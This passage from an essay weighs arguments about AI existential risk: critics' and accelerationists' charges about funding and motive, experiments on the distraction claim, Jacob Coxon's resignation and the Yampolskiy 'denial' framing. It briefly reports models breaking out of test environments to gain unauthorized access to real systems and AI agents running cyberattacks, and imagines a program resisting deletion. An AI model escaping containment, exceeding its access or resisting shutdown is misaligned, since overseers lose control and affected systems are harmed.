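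The comparison with religion is common. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of existential risk, quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics said the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Salvaggio's account of the mood at these conferences may well be accurate, but like other dissenters' complaints, it is weak evidence of who is right.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who published the book *The AI Con* in 2025, concentrate on motive. In *The Myth of AGI*, an article that recommends the book, Hanna complains that AGI, a "poorly defined, fuzzy concept", has an outsized effect on policy. The article advises anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to paper over. But a reader who followed this advice would be just as suspicious of a true warning as of a false one.

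The complaint about definitions is better. Without an agreed definition of AGI, nobody can say whether a forecast of AGI by 2030 came true. Advocates can avoid this problem by describing particular abilities. A program that could copy itself onto other people's computers and defeat every attempt to delete it would be dangerous whether or not anyone called it AGI.

Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* appeared in The Intercept days after the heads of the big AI companies called for slower development. Lennard (2026) asks why three multibillionaires would agree that their own products might be too dangerous. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. She then sets aside what the executives believe and calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with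 known harms. Such talk may be convenient, but it would be convenient whether or not the risk was real.

### Objections to the risk argument

Some critics do address the risk argument itself. Salvaggio says that belief in AGI depends on anecdotes and on faith that larger models will keep improving, and that many apparent improvements are design tricks that make a program seem more trustworthy. This last claim can be tested, and it has held up poorly. Better presentation doesn't explain the cyberattacks by AI agents that Amodei described in September 2026, or AI's role in building its successors. Salvaggio also worries that talk of superhuman AI will lead people to trust systems that are still unreliable, which could be a valid concern even if the progress is real.

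In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch say that they take long-term risks seriously but that effective altruism and longtermism have "powerful supporters" and "outsized resources". They attribute this partly to political activity, "especially from the current US administration". This fits awkwardly with the view of David Sacks, a former official of that administration, who suspects that people warning about AI risk want regulatory capture.

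Müller and Spielkamp object mainly to the way longtermists use expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by what is at stake. Suppose that human extinction would prevent 10 trillion future lives. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would then be worth 10 million lives on average, more than any hospital could save. They argue that this method lets a speculative disaster override any present concern, including human rights.

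This is a good objection to some longtermist arguments, but concern about AI does not depend on counting trillions of future people. A 1% chance of killing the roughly 8 billion people alive today would mean 80 million expected deaths. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether 1% is a reasonable estimate.

Müller and Spielkamp doubt that anyone can know the probabilities, because estimates about AGI come from asking experts for their personal judgments about something that has never happened, whereas the probability that a coin lands heads comes from many tosses. They are right, but anyone who says the chance is negligible is also making a personal judgment without a track record. The lack of data is a reason to distrust precise figures from both sides.

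Müller and Spielkamp also suggest that longtermists may overlook slower routes to catastrophe. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate when a threat to humanity appeared. The two writers admit that showing that longtermists have this bias would take empirical research. Still, their argument is about which dangers matter most, and it could persuade someone who is very worried about extinction.

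The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the advocates' central argument, which is that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gain power because power helps with nearly everything. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis and that none of the leading defenses establishes one. For instance, many systems might find a little more money or computing power useful, but it does not follow that they would try to take control from everybody. If Thorstad is right, the argument for AI risk is missing an important step, regardless of who funded his research.

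### How AI safety became a community

In a 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, studied how people come to work on AI safety and share its assumptions. They described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge, and examined four channels through which it grows: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and competitions with cash prizes. They describe a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models. The student later realizes that the same community has guided each of these decisions and is now shaping how governments think about AI.

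The study is useful for judging how much it matters that many researchers share a view, since those who came through the same groups, books and forums may not have reached their conclusions independently. But Ahmed and her colleagues described how the community produces its claims and did not test whether they are true. They also chose not to examine other communities in depth, so the study cannot show whether AI safety is unusual. AI ethics has its own conferences, fellowships and standard readings, and a student could drift into it in much the same way.

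Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far the safety and ethics communities have separated. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified them by whether they used safety vocabulary, ethics vocabulary or both, and mapped their co-authorships. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp.

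Some of Roytburg and Miller's other figures make the gap look smaller. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used both safety and ethics vocabulary. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two camps, which Roytburg and Miller present as a sign of fragility. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration would exist in any network of this shape. They also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five co-author links, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

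The two camps work together less than chance would predict, though the difference is moderate on some measures. Co-authorship data cannot show whether people read each other's work or which camp is right.

### Testing the distraction claim

Many ethics critics say that talk about extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The argument has three steps:

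1. Lawmakers, journalists and donors have limited time and money.
2. Talk about extinction uses up some that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
3. As a result, people do less about those harms.

The first step is obviously true. The second, about what would have happened otherwise, could easily be false. A frightening story about AI might instead draw attention away from unrelated topics, such as tax policy or football, and it might make people more interested in AI's other dangers.

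Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the dangers.

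The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms.

One result in the second experiment supported the critics. The catastrophic headlines lowered people's ratings of how much impact present harms would have by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just over the conventional limit of 0.05. If 6% would serve as well as 5%, as Boaz Miller holds, then missing that limit is not enough reason to dismiss the result. However, the third experiment, which was larger, found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily have been chance.

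The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not distract ordinary people from bias or job losses. But the main results come from participants rating each danger separately, so they did not have to choose between concerns, as a legislator with time for only one hearing would. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

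*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looked at institutions and found the distraction claim largely unsupported. It points out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the motive test applies here too. Readers can check the laws for themselves, but other examples might have supported a different conclusion, and even the vetoed bill had taken up California legislators' time.

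Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady as concern about extinction rose. Greater interest in extinction was associated with slightly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and slightly fewer for copyright. For most topics, Grunewald could not distinguish the effect from zero. He controlled for general interest in AI, but acknowledges that other factors probably still influence both kinds of search, and calls this evidence weak.

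Grants did not stop either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. These figures rule out a collapse in funding, but the grants might have been larger if nobody had been talking about extinction.

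The critics' best evidence may be how AI companies spend their money. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. If executives cut those teams to pay for AI safety, then AI safety did draw resources away from current harms. But they might have cut the teams simply to save money, and outsiders rarely see the internal budgets that would settle the question.

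### Who funds the critics

If research priorities follow funding in AI safety, they should in AI ethics too, and its funders should get the same scrutiny. In 2021, Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1 million each from the Ford and MacArthur Foundations, whose endowments came from car and insurance fortunes respectively. Gebru's essay names AI safety's donors but not DAIR's, and Müller and Spielkamp discuss a large safety funder's influence in Washington without discussing who funds AlgorithmWatch.

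The critics' best reply is that funding is different from power. The Ford Foundation is not known to sell AI models, whereas Tallinn and Moskovitz have funded AI safety research and also invested in Anthropic, so they have a financial interest in one of the companies whose products that research is supposed to judge. Companies also decide what to build and can influence what the public understands by "safe". De, Lima and Zou (2026) analyzed leading AI companies' public statements about safety and argued that the wording strengthens the companies' claim to authority.

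This reply justifies treating the two kinds of funding differently. An investor in an AI company has a larger conflict of interest than a foundation with no stake in one, and it is reasonable to want outsiders to check what the company reports about its own models. But the investor might either exaggerate the product's power to impress other investors or play down its danger to keep customers and regulators calm. The reply also does not apply equally to everyone who worries about extinction, since a researcher at a small safety nonprofit may have no shares in an AI company and no more say over what it builds than a researcher at DAIR.

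## Accelerationists and the charge of a funded campaign of alarm

Accelerationists distrust the donors behind AI safety as much as Gebru does, but they blame the donors for trying to stop the race to build AGI, while Gebru blames them for starting it.

Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this complaint in June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* used the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Baptists and bootleggers", which describes two groups that benefited from or believed in the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that drink ruined lives, while bootleggers gained from it because they could sell illegal liquor. Andreessen thought that AI regulation had both kinds of supporter, with Baptists who really fear a catastrophe and bootleggers who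 are chief executives and would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source models. He warned that the bootleggers tend to win. He also wrote that people who receive a salary or a grant for spreading panic about AI are probably bootleggers themselves.

Andreessen acknowledged that people's arguments need an answer even after their motives are exposed. He argued that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also complained that the advocates offer no testable hypothesis. But a program does not have to be alive to work against people. A chess program, for example, defends its king because losing the king means losing the game. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained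 unauthorized access to real computer systems. These incidents fall far short of a takeover, but they make human control harder to take for granted than it was in 2023.

Andreessen's test also applies to him, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI startups that could lose money under regulation. Similarly, the brewers and saloonkeepers who campaigned against Prohibition had as much at stake as the bootleggers.

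Andreessen sounded more embattled in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he published that October. It opens with "We are being lied to" and describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, under names that include existential risk, tech ethics and sustainability. His list puts AI risk advocates and AI ethics critics on the same side, which most of them would not expect. The complaint is also unusual for a billionaire who runs one of Silicon Valley's best-known investment firms.

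The manifesto's most serious argument is that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI would prevent 5 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then lead to 5 million deaths. But if the delay lowered the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average. The delay would save lives overall if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Andreessen thinks there is hardly any such risk, and calling the other side liars does not help anyone decide whether he is right.

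The manifesto recommends the work of "Beff Jezos", an anonymous account that promoted the effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc. The name mocks effective altruism. In December 2023 Forbes identified the account's owner as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a company to design AI hardware. Verdon and his collaborators start from a theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that capture and use up energy more effectively. They see life, markets and AI as examples, and conclude that people should help the process along.

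Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people may have good reasons to resist what tends to happen. The theory would also fit a future in which machines replaced people and used more energy, and an early statement of the movement's principles disclaimed any special loyalty to biological life. Some effective accelerationists may therefore be less confident than Andreessen that people will stay in charge, and less troubled if they don't.

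### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By November 2025 a White House official was making the accusation. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind Americans' distrust of AI. The Fortune journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he meant a network of effective altruist billionaires who had spent $1 billion. Sacks took his account of the network from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped its groups and donors.

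Sacks cited a poll as evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked. In it, 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, including how fast their economies have grown and how freely their newspapers can criticize technology. Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which contains both figures, also reports 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. The influence of American donors on American opinion would not explain why the Dutch are similarly distrustful.

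Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. A billion-dollar campaign about extinction should have made people fear extinction above all. It could also have made them a little more worried about present harms, as in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, but that effect was far too small to explain a gap like the one between China and the United States.

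Adelstein also disputed that the network acts as one. Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs, and he thinks they share a vocabulary more than a plan. Weiss-Blatt calls the movement "top down". Both descriptions could be partly true, because a donor can choose which groups to fund without telling them what to write.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that his warning was not a "marketing stunt".

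Fortune reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation by OpenAI's Jan Leike, according to the blogger paddo (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Within a month, Coxon was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing alongside representatives of large AI companies (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

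Some skeptics thought the whole episode looked planned. The researcher Parker Thayer called the thread the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes Thayer's evidence. AI risk advocates had shared the thread in its first minutes, when shares most affect how widely X's algorithm spreads a post. Thayer traced these advocates to overlapping funding networks, including Moskovitz's and Tallinn's, and pointed out that both men had invested in Anthropic. He also found it suspicious that Coxon resigned so soon before a radical AI bill.

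The funding links Thayer cites are real, but early sharing of the warning is weak evidence of a plan. People who fear AI would rush to share a dramatic warning from an insider even if nobody had told them it was coming. His account of the motive also has a problem, because investors in Anthropic might profit from rules that burden its rivals but would lose a fortune if Democrats regulated AI out of existence.

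Musk replied to Thayer that "the groundwork for this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been laid over a long time, and that Coxon's thread had set it off. The following Monday, Musk said on a podcast that the danger of AI was very significant. When many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, he added, "I think we should believe them" (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). The same week, he endorsed Amodei's call for slower development.

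Musk's two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since people can stage a publicity campaign about a real danger. His financial interests do little to explain them, because knowing those interests would not have let anyone predict which statement he would make. He owns an AI company that competes with Anthropic, which might explain the first. But according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from his company SpaceX, which might explain the second.

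Coxon had less to gain. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity in Anthropic by leaving. In an interview cited in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he explained that he had not stayed long enough for his shares to vest, so he would not profit if his warnings raised the company's value. He was therefore unlikely to have been trying to drive up the share price, though he might still have wanted attention or a new career in advocacy.

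The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon already belonged to the effective altruism movement when he took jobs at AI companies, that he took them in order to change the companies, and that he timed his departure, rather than being an ordinary programmer alarmed by his work. In 2022, before working on large language models, Coxon had reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel conceded that the exact sum was now "online gossip" and that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

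Two weeks after the resignation, the news outlet Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organization. One anonymous source also said the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a prominent safety advocate, and that these overlapped with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the outlet's summary in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, and the conservative site RedState covered the story in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026).

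The report is unremarkable if the firm started helping only after the thread went viral, because anyone with a hundred million readers and calls to answer might want help. But if the firm had booked Soares beforehand, somebody knew what was coming, which would support Thayer's claim of a plan and make Coxon's denial misleading. Coxon's honesty matters because he was speaking as a witness to what happens inside the companies.

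Still, the most important parts of Coxon's testimony do not depend on his word alone, because Hubinger agreed with them while working at Anthropic. Admitting that your employer has no plan to prevent a disaster is an unlikely way to promote its products. Dave Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepted that such people mean what they say, but he did not think that others should therefore believe them. He pointed out that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writings. So Hubinger's agreement is good evidence about how Anthropic operates, but it adds less to the case that AI will escape control, since he and Coxon may have learned that argument from the same community.

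### Model Republic's analysis of the backlash

Some advocates responded by investigating the skeptics. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis for the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) asked whether the criticism after Coxon's resignation was honest skepticism or a coordinated campaign. Johnston is not a neutral observer, since he founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises.

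Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that had promoted criticism of AI safety. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing the AI evaluation group METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay.

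Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with a stake in the outcome, including the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Andreessen Horowitz funds some of this political advocacy. Johnston also found critics with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few on the left who dismissed the warnings as industry hype.

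This is good evidence that powerful organizations took part in the backlash, which makes it harder for them to pose as outsiders. It is much weaker evidence of coordination, because Johnston chose the accounts for promoting the criticism and so was bound to find them promoting it. One would also expect the sudden rise in all nine lines of attack if dozens of people had separately read the same alarming thread and disliked it. To learn how much of the criticism came from the industry, a researcher could draw a random sample of all critical posts from those weeks, count how many came from people with industry ties, and do the same for posts supporting Coxon. Showing coordination would require further evidence, such as shared instructions, payments, or identical unusual phrases appearing on several accounts at once.

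Johnston conceded that AI safety has many well-funded groups and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. He wrote that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets." His reasoning is also close to Thayer's, since both looked at who spread a message, traced those people to rich backers, and found the timing suspicious. Anyone convinced by one argument should find the other at least somewhat persuasive.

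Chains of association can also be long. In an earlier investigation described by Tom's Hardware, Johnston linked a news site called Acutus to OpenAI's political operation. X users had shared the site's articles only four times, and about half of that engagement came from the president of a public relations firm. The firm's clients include a consulting company whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Coxon's critics similarly linked a scholarship to a foundation, the foundation to Moskovitz, and Moskovitz to Anthropic through his shares in the company. Each link may be accurate, but in a small industry a patient researcher can probably connect almost any two people.

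### The regulatory-capture argument

Many of these accusations rest on the idea of regulatory capture. After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, described the record-setting sale as the culmination of a long campaign to amplify fear and tilt the rules in the company's favor. The full argument goes roughly like this:

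1. AI companies' warnings frighten the public.
2. Public fear leads lawmakers to regulate AI.
3. The leading companies influence the rules.
4. The rules cost smaller companies proportionally more, so the leaders face less competition.
5. The leaders give their warnings for this reason.
6. Therefore nobody should believe the warnings.

The events of September 2026 support the claim that warnings can lead to pressure for regulation. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than over the previous year, and many lawmakers called for new rules. But the warning that started this came from someone who had just left his employer and accused it of recklessness.

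Companies have lobbyists, and they have technical knowledge that lawmakers lack, so they may well influence the rules. But they can also lose control of a push for regulation that they start. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would hit the leading companies hardest, because they are the closest to building it.

The effect on competition depends on how a law is written. Suppose a safety audit costs $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and half of revenue for a startup that takes in $40 million. A law that required both to do the audit would protect the larger company, while one that exempted the startup would favor the startup. Readers can check a bill's text for such an exemption without guessing at anybody's motives.

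Legum, who is suspicious of the executives, called Amodei's proposals relatively toothless and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down. This is a fair reason to doubt how much Amodei would give up for safety. But toothless proposals fit poorly with regulatory capture, because weak rules would not keep competitors out.

The argument is harder to dismiss when it doesn't allege a plot. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. That could happen even if everyone who gave a warning was sincere. Advocates of AI safety policies would have to show that the policies avoid these effects or do enough good to outweigh them.

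The last step is to conclude from the leaders' motives that their warnings are false, which is the genetic fallacy again. Sprinkler makers profit from fire codes, but the risk of hotel fires is still real.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Scott Alexander called three versions of the charge clearly false: that companies warn of danger to make their products look powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to capture regulators. He argued that independent experts are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

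To show that independent experts are worried, Alexander cites a survey in which over half of AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also cites Hinton and Bengio, and people who gave up jobs at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

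This is strong evidence that company money did not create the fear. It doesn't establish Alexander's broader claim that company employees are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders. That would require comparing rates in the two groups, and he mostly offers a list of people chosen because they were worried. They are also not all independent of one another, since Alexander himself wrote a well-known AI forecast with Kokotajlo.

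Sincere outsiders also don't refute Andreessen, because his theory of bootleggers and Baptists requires them. Evidence that the supposed bootleggers were sincere all along would count against him, and Alexander's second argument supplies some. He links to a 62-page discussion of AI risk strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others from October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said in an interview that he hoped AI organizations could cooperate on safety. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race. According to a *New Yorker* account that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

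Musk and Altman also voiced their fear of AI before their AI companies existed, so they cannot have invented it to protect those companies. Musk compared work on AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. In February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

But a sincere belief can become profitable. Amodei may have believed in the danger since 2013 and still prefer whichever reasonable safety rules suit Anthropic. The early documents are good evidence of why he believes in the danger, but much weaker evidence of why he favors a particular law.

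Goertzel and Alexander also draw opposite conclusions from early belief. Goertzel uses Coxon's earlier ties to effective altruism to discredit him, while Alexander uses Amodei's earlier fears to defend him. Both inferences are partly sound. Someone who feared AI before joining the industry probably did not adopt the fear for money, but did not learn it from the industry's secrets either.

Alexander's claim that a plot would be foolish is plausible. Tobacco companies paid to make their product look safer than it was, and a company that says its product might kill everyone invites lawsuits, bans and nervous customers. Still, executives sometimes do foolish things, and a warning about AI can make the product sound more useful, which a cancer warning doesn't do for cigarettes. A model that could take over the internet sounds capable enough to handle a company's accounts. Anthropic's record share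 sale came only two months after its chief executive's gravest warning, which may have had nothing to do with the sale's success but evidently did not prevent it.

Alexander notes in brackets that the third "godfather" of AI, Yann LeCun, "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". The remark is fair if read narrowly. If company money explained the alarm, LeCun should be the most alarmed of the three, but he is the least. That counts a little against the theory that money causes alarm, although three people are a tiny sample.

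Many readers will take the remark to mean that LeCun is calm because of his company, which is the kind of reasoning Alexander spends the essay rejecting. LeCun deserves the same test as Amodei, and he does fairly well on it. He co-wrote the article *Don't Fear the Terminator* in 2019, years before he started his present company, so that company cannot be the source of his view. But he was working for Facebook then, whereas Amodei had no job in technology in 2013, so the record rules out a financial motive more clearly for Amodei's original belief than for LeCun's.

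## How AI risk advocates use consensus, denial and crank labels

Alexander's aside about LeCun is mild compared with what some advocates have written about skeptics in general. Yampolskiy was using the term "AI risk denier" in print by 2015. In his 2021 survey of skepticism, he defined AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He adapted this wording from Wikipedia's page on climate change denial and compared AI companies to the tobacco and oil companies that hid the dangers of their products.

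### The climate analogy

The word "denial" is fair in the climate debate because scientists in several fields, working separately, have reached the same conclusion. Physicists can show in a laboratory that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and other researchers measure the warming in oceans, ice and air. Most of them did not choose their field because they already believed in global warming. For the word to be as fair in the AI debate, claims about AI risk would need similar evidence, and similar agreement among people who had not joined the field because they were worried about AI.

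In 2021, Yampolskiy's evidence of a consensus was mainly a set of open letters with thousands of signatures. One letter was about autonomous weapons, which an army can misuse even if the machines stay under human control. People can also ask for more safety research without believing that AI could kill everyone. He also referred to the consensus "of the AI Safety community", but people who think AI is safe seldom work in that field. In his conclusion, he wrote that the field had started outside academia because most mainstream AI researchers were skeptical.

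Seth Baum, a risk researcher who commented on a draft of the paper, had written in 2018 that there was no consensus on superintelligence. He pointed out that climate forecasts rest on fairly simple physics, while AI forecasts depend on the much less clear concept of intelligence. Yampolskiy repeated Baum's advice to "redouble efforts to build scientific consensus", which suggests that there wasn't one yet.

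Yampolskiy partly recognized the problem. He thought "denial" was the right word for people who see no danger in existing AI systems, and "skepticism" the fairer word for doubts about superintelligence, since nobody can test a machine that does not exist yet. But he did not keep to this distinction when he proposed reducing "denialism" by rewriting the recommendations of the 2009 panel, which had doubted an intelligence explosion. AI agents have since attacked real computer systems, which strengthens the evidence of danger but does not make the label accurate for 2021.

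One of Yampolskiy's arguments does not depend on a consensus. He wants AI developers to have to show that their systems are safe, just as a drug company has to show that its drug is safe before selling it, without patients having to prove that it is poisonous. This seems reasonable, but he also says that it is impractical to prove that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone, and that proving how a capable AI will behave in unfamiliar situations is even harder. If no developer can meet the standard, requiring it amounts to a ban. He does suggest considering a temporary moratorium on AGI research, but that proposal needs its own defense, including an account of what people would lose by waiting.

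### Which experts count

Yampolskiy also sorted the skeptics into groups. Some are "non-experts", such as web developers and psychologists. Some are "wrong experts", researchers who know how to build AI but not how to make it safe, much as an expert on cement may not know where to put the emergency exits. Others have a conflict of interest because they earn their living from AI. Each can be a good reason to treat someone's views with caution, but he relaxes some of his rules when they would count against advocates.

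| Question | Yampolskiy's answer about skeptics | Yampolskiy's answer about advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Does majority opinion matter? | No. If every mathematician believed that 2 + 2 = 5, it would still be false. | Yes. Deniers contradict the scientific consensus. |
| Do people from other fields count? | Hardly. Nobody asks business executives about cancer. | Yes. Mentioning Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates is good practice when introducing the topic. |
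| Do critics need specialist training? | Yes. Its absence should heavily discount their opinions. | Not in programming. People can understand the danger of a pandemic without working in a laboratory. |

Some of this is defensible. The recommendation to mention Hawking and Gates comes from research on communicating with the public, and Yampolskiy may not consider their opinions evidence. He is also right that people can recognize some dangers without being able to write code. But people can also recognize some good reassurances without that skill, so a psychologist can spot a flaw in a philosopher's case for danger just as the philosopher can spot one in the builders' case for safety.

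The answers about majority opinion are harder to reconcile. Yampolskiy lists "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" among the "biased objections". He replies that the claim misrepresents what researchers think, and that it would be irrelevant even if true. Surveys can test the first reply, which may be correct, but the second would make his own appeal to consensus irrelevant too. He then uses Galileo reasoning, pointing out that most scientists were wrong about continental drift just before they changed their minds. New evidence from the sea floor persuaded the geologists.

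Yampolskiy writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. No reader could disprove this, because an advocate can always say that an unconvinced reader is not sharp enough or has read the wrong things. To his credit, Yampolskiy says that skeptics are generally smart and ethical, and he discloses that he would benefit if AI safety flourished. He also makes the good suggestion that impartial juries of scientists from outside the field weigh the evidence, although under his own categories every juror would be a non-expert or a wrong expert.

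Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy published a longer survey in 2023. They sorted skeptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they had no category for arguments that might be correct. In a section on gatekeeping and authority bias, they criticized skeptics for claiming that only people who build AI are qualified to judge its risks. In the same section, they accused AI researchers of "epistemic trespassing", or passing judgment outside their own field, and suggested that AI safety experts should evaluate the researchers' claims.

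In a footnote, the two authors mention that astrology may have experts too, although people dispute whether the subject is valid. This is a serious problem for their suggestion, because astrologers know the most about astrology, but asking them whether it works would be pointless. AI safety is far more scientific than astrology, but outsiders need some independent reason to think so before they defer to its specialists. The community also helps decide who counts as a specialist. Transformer reports that researchers who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, must first win the trust of existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough.

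The 2023 survey quotes a warning about another way agreement can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people hear the basic case for AI risk. Of these, 900 are unconvinced and go back to their other work, while the other 100 are convinced and study the more advanced arguments. If 5 of those 100 later change their minds, 95% of the people who know the literature will be believers, and they will have learned a reply to almost anything the 900 might say. This could happen even if the advanced arguments were poor. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy suggest that this filtering might explain why so many weak skeptical arguments reach the public. It could equally explain why the people who know the most about AI risk tend to agree about it.

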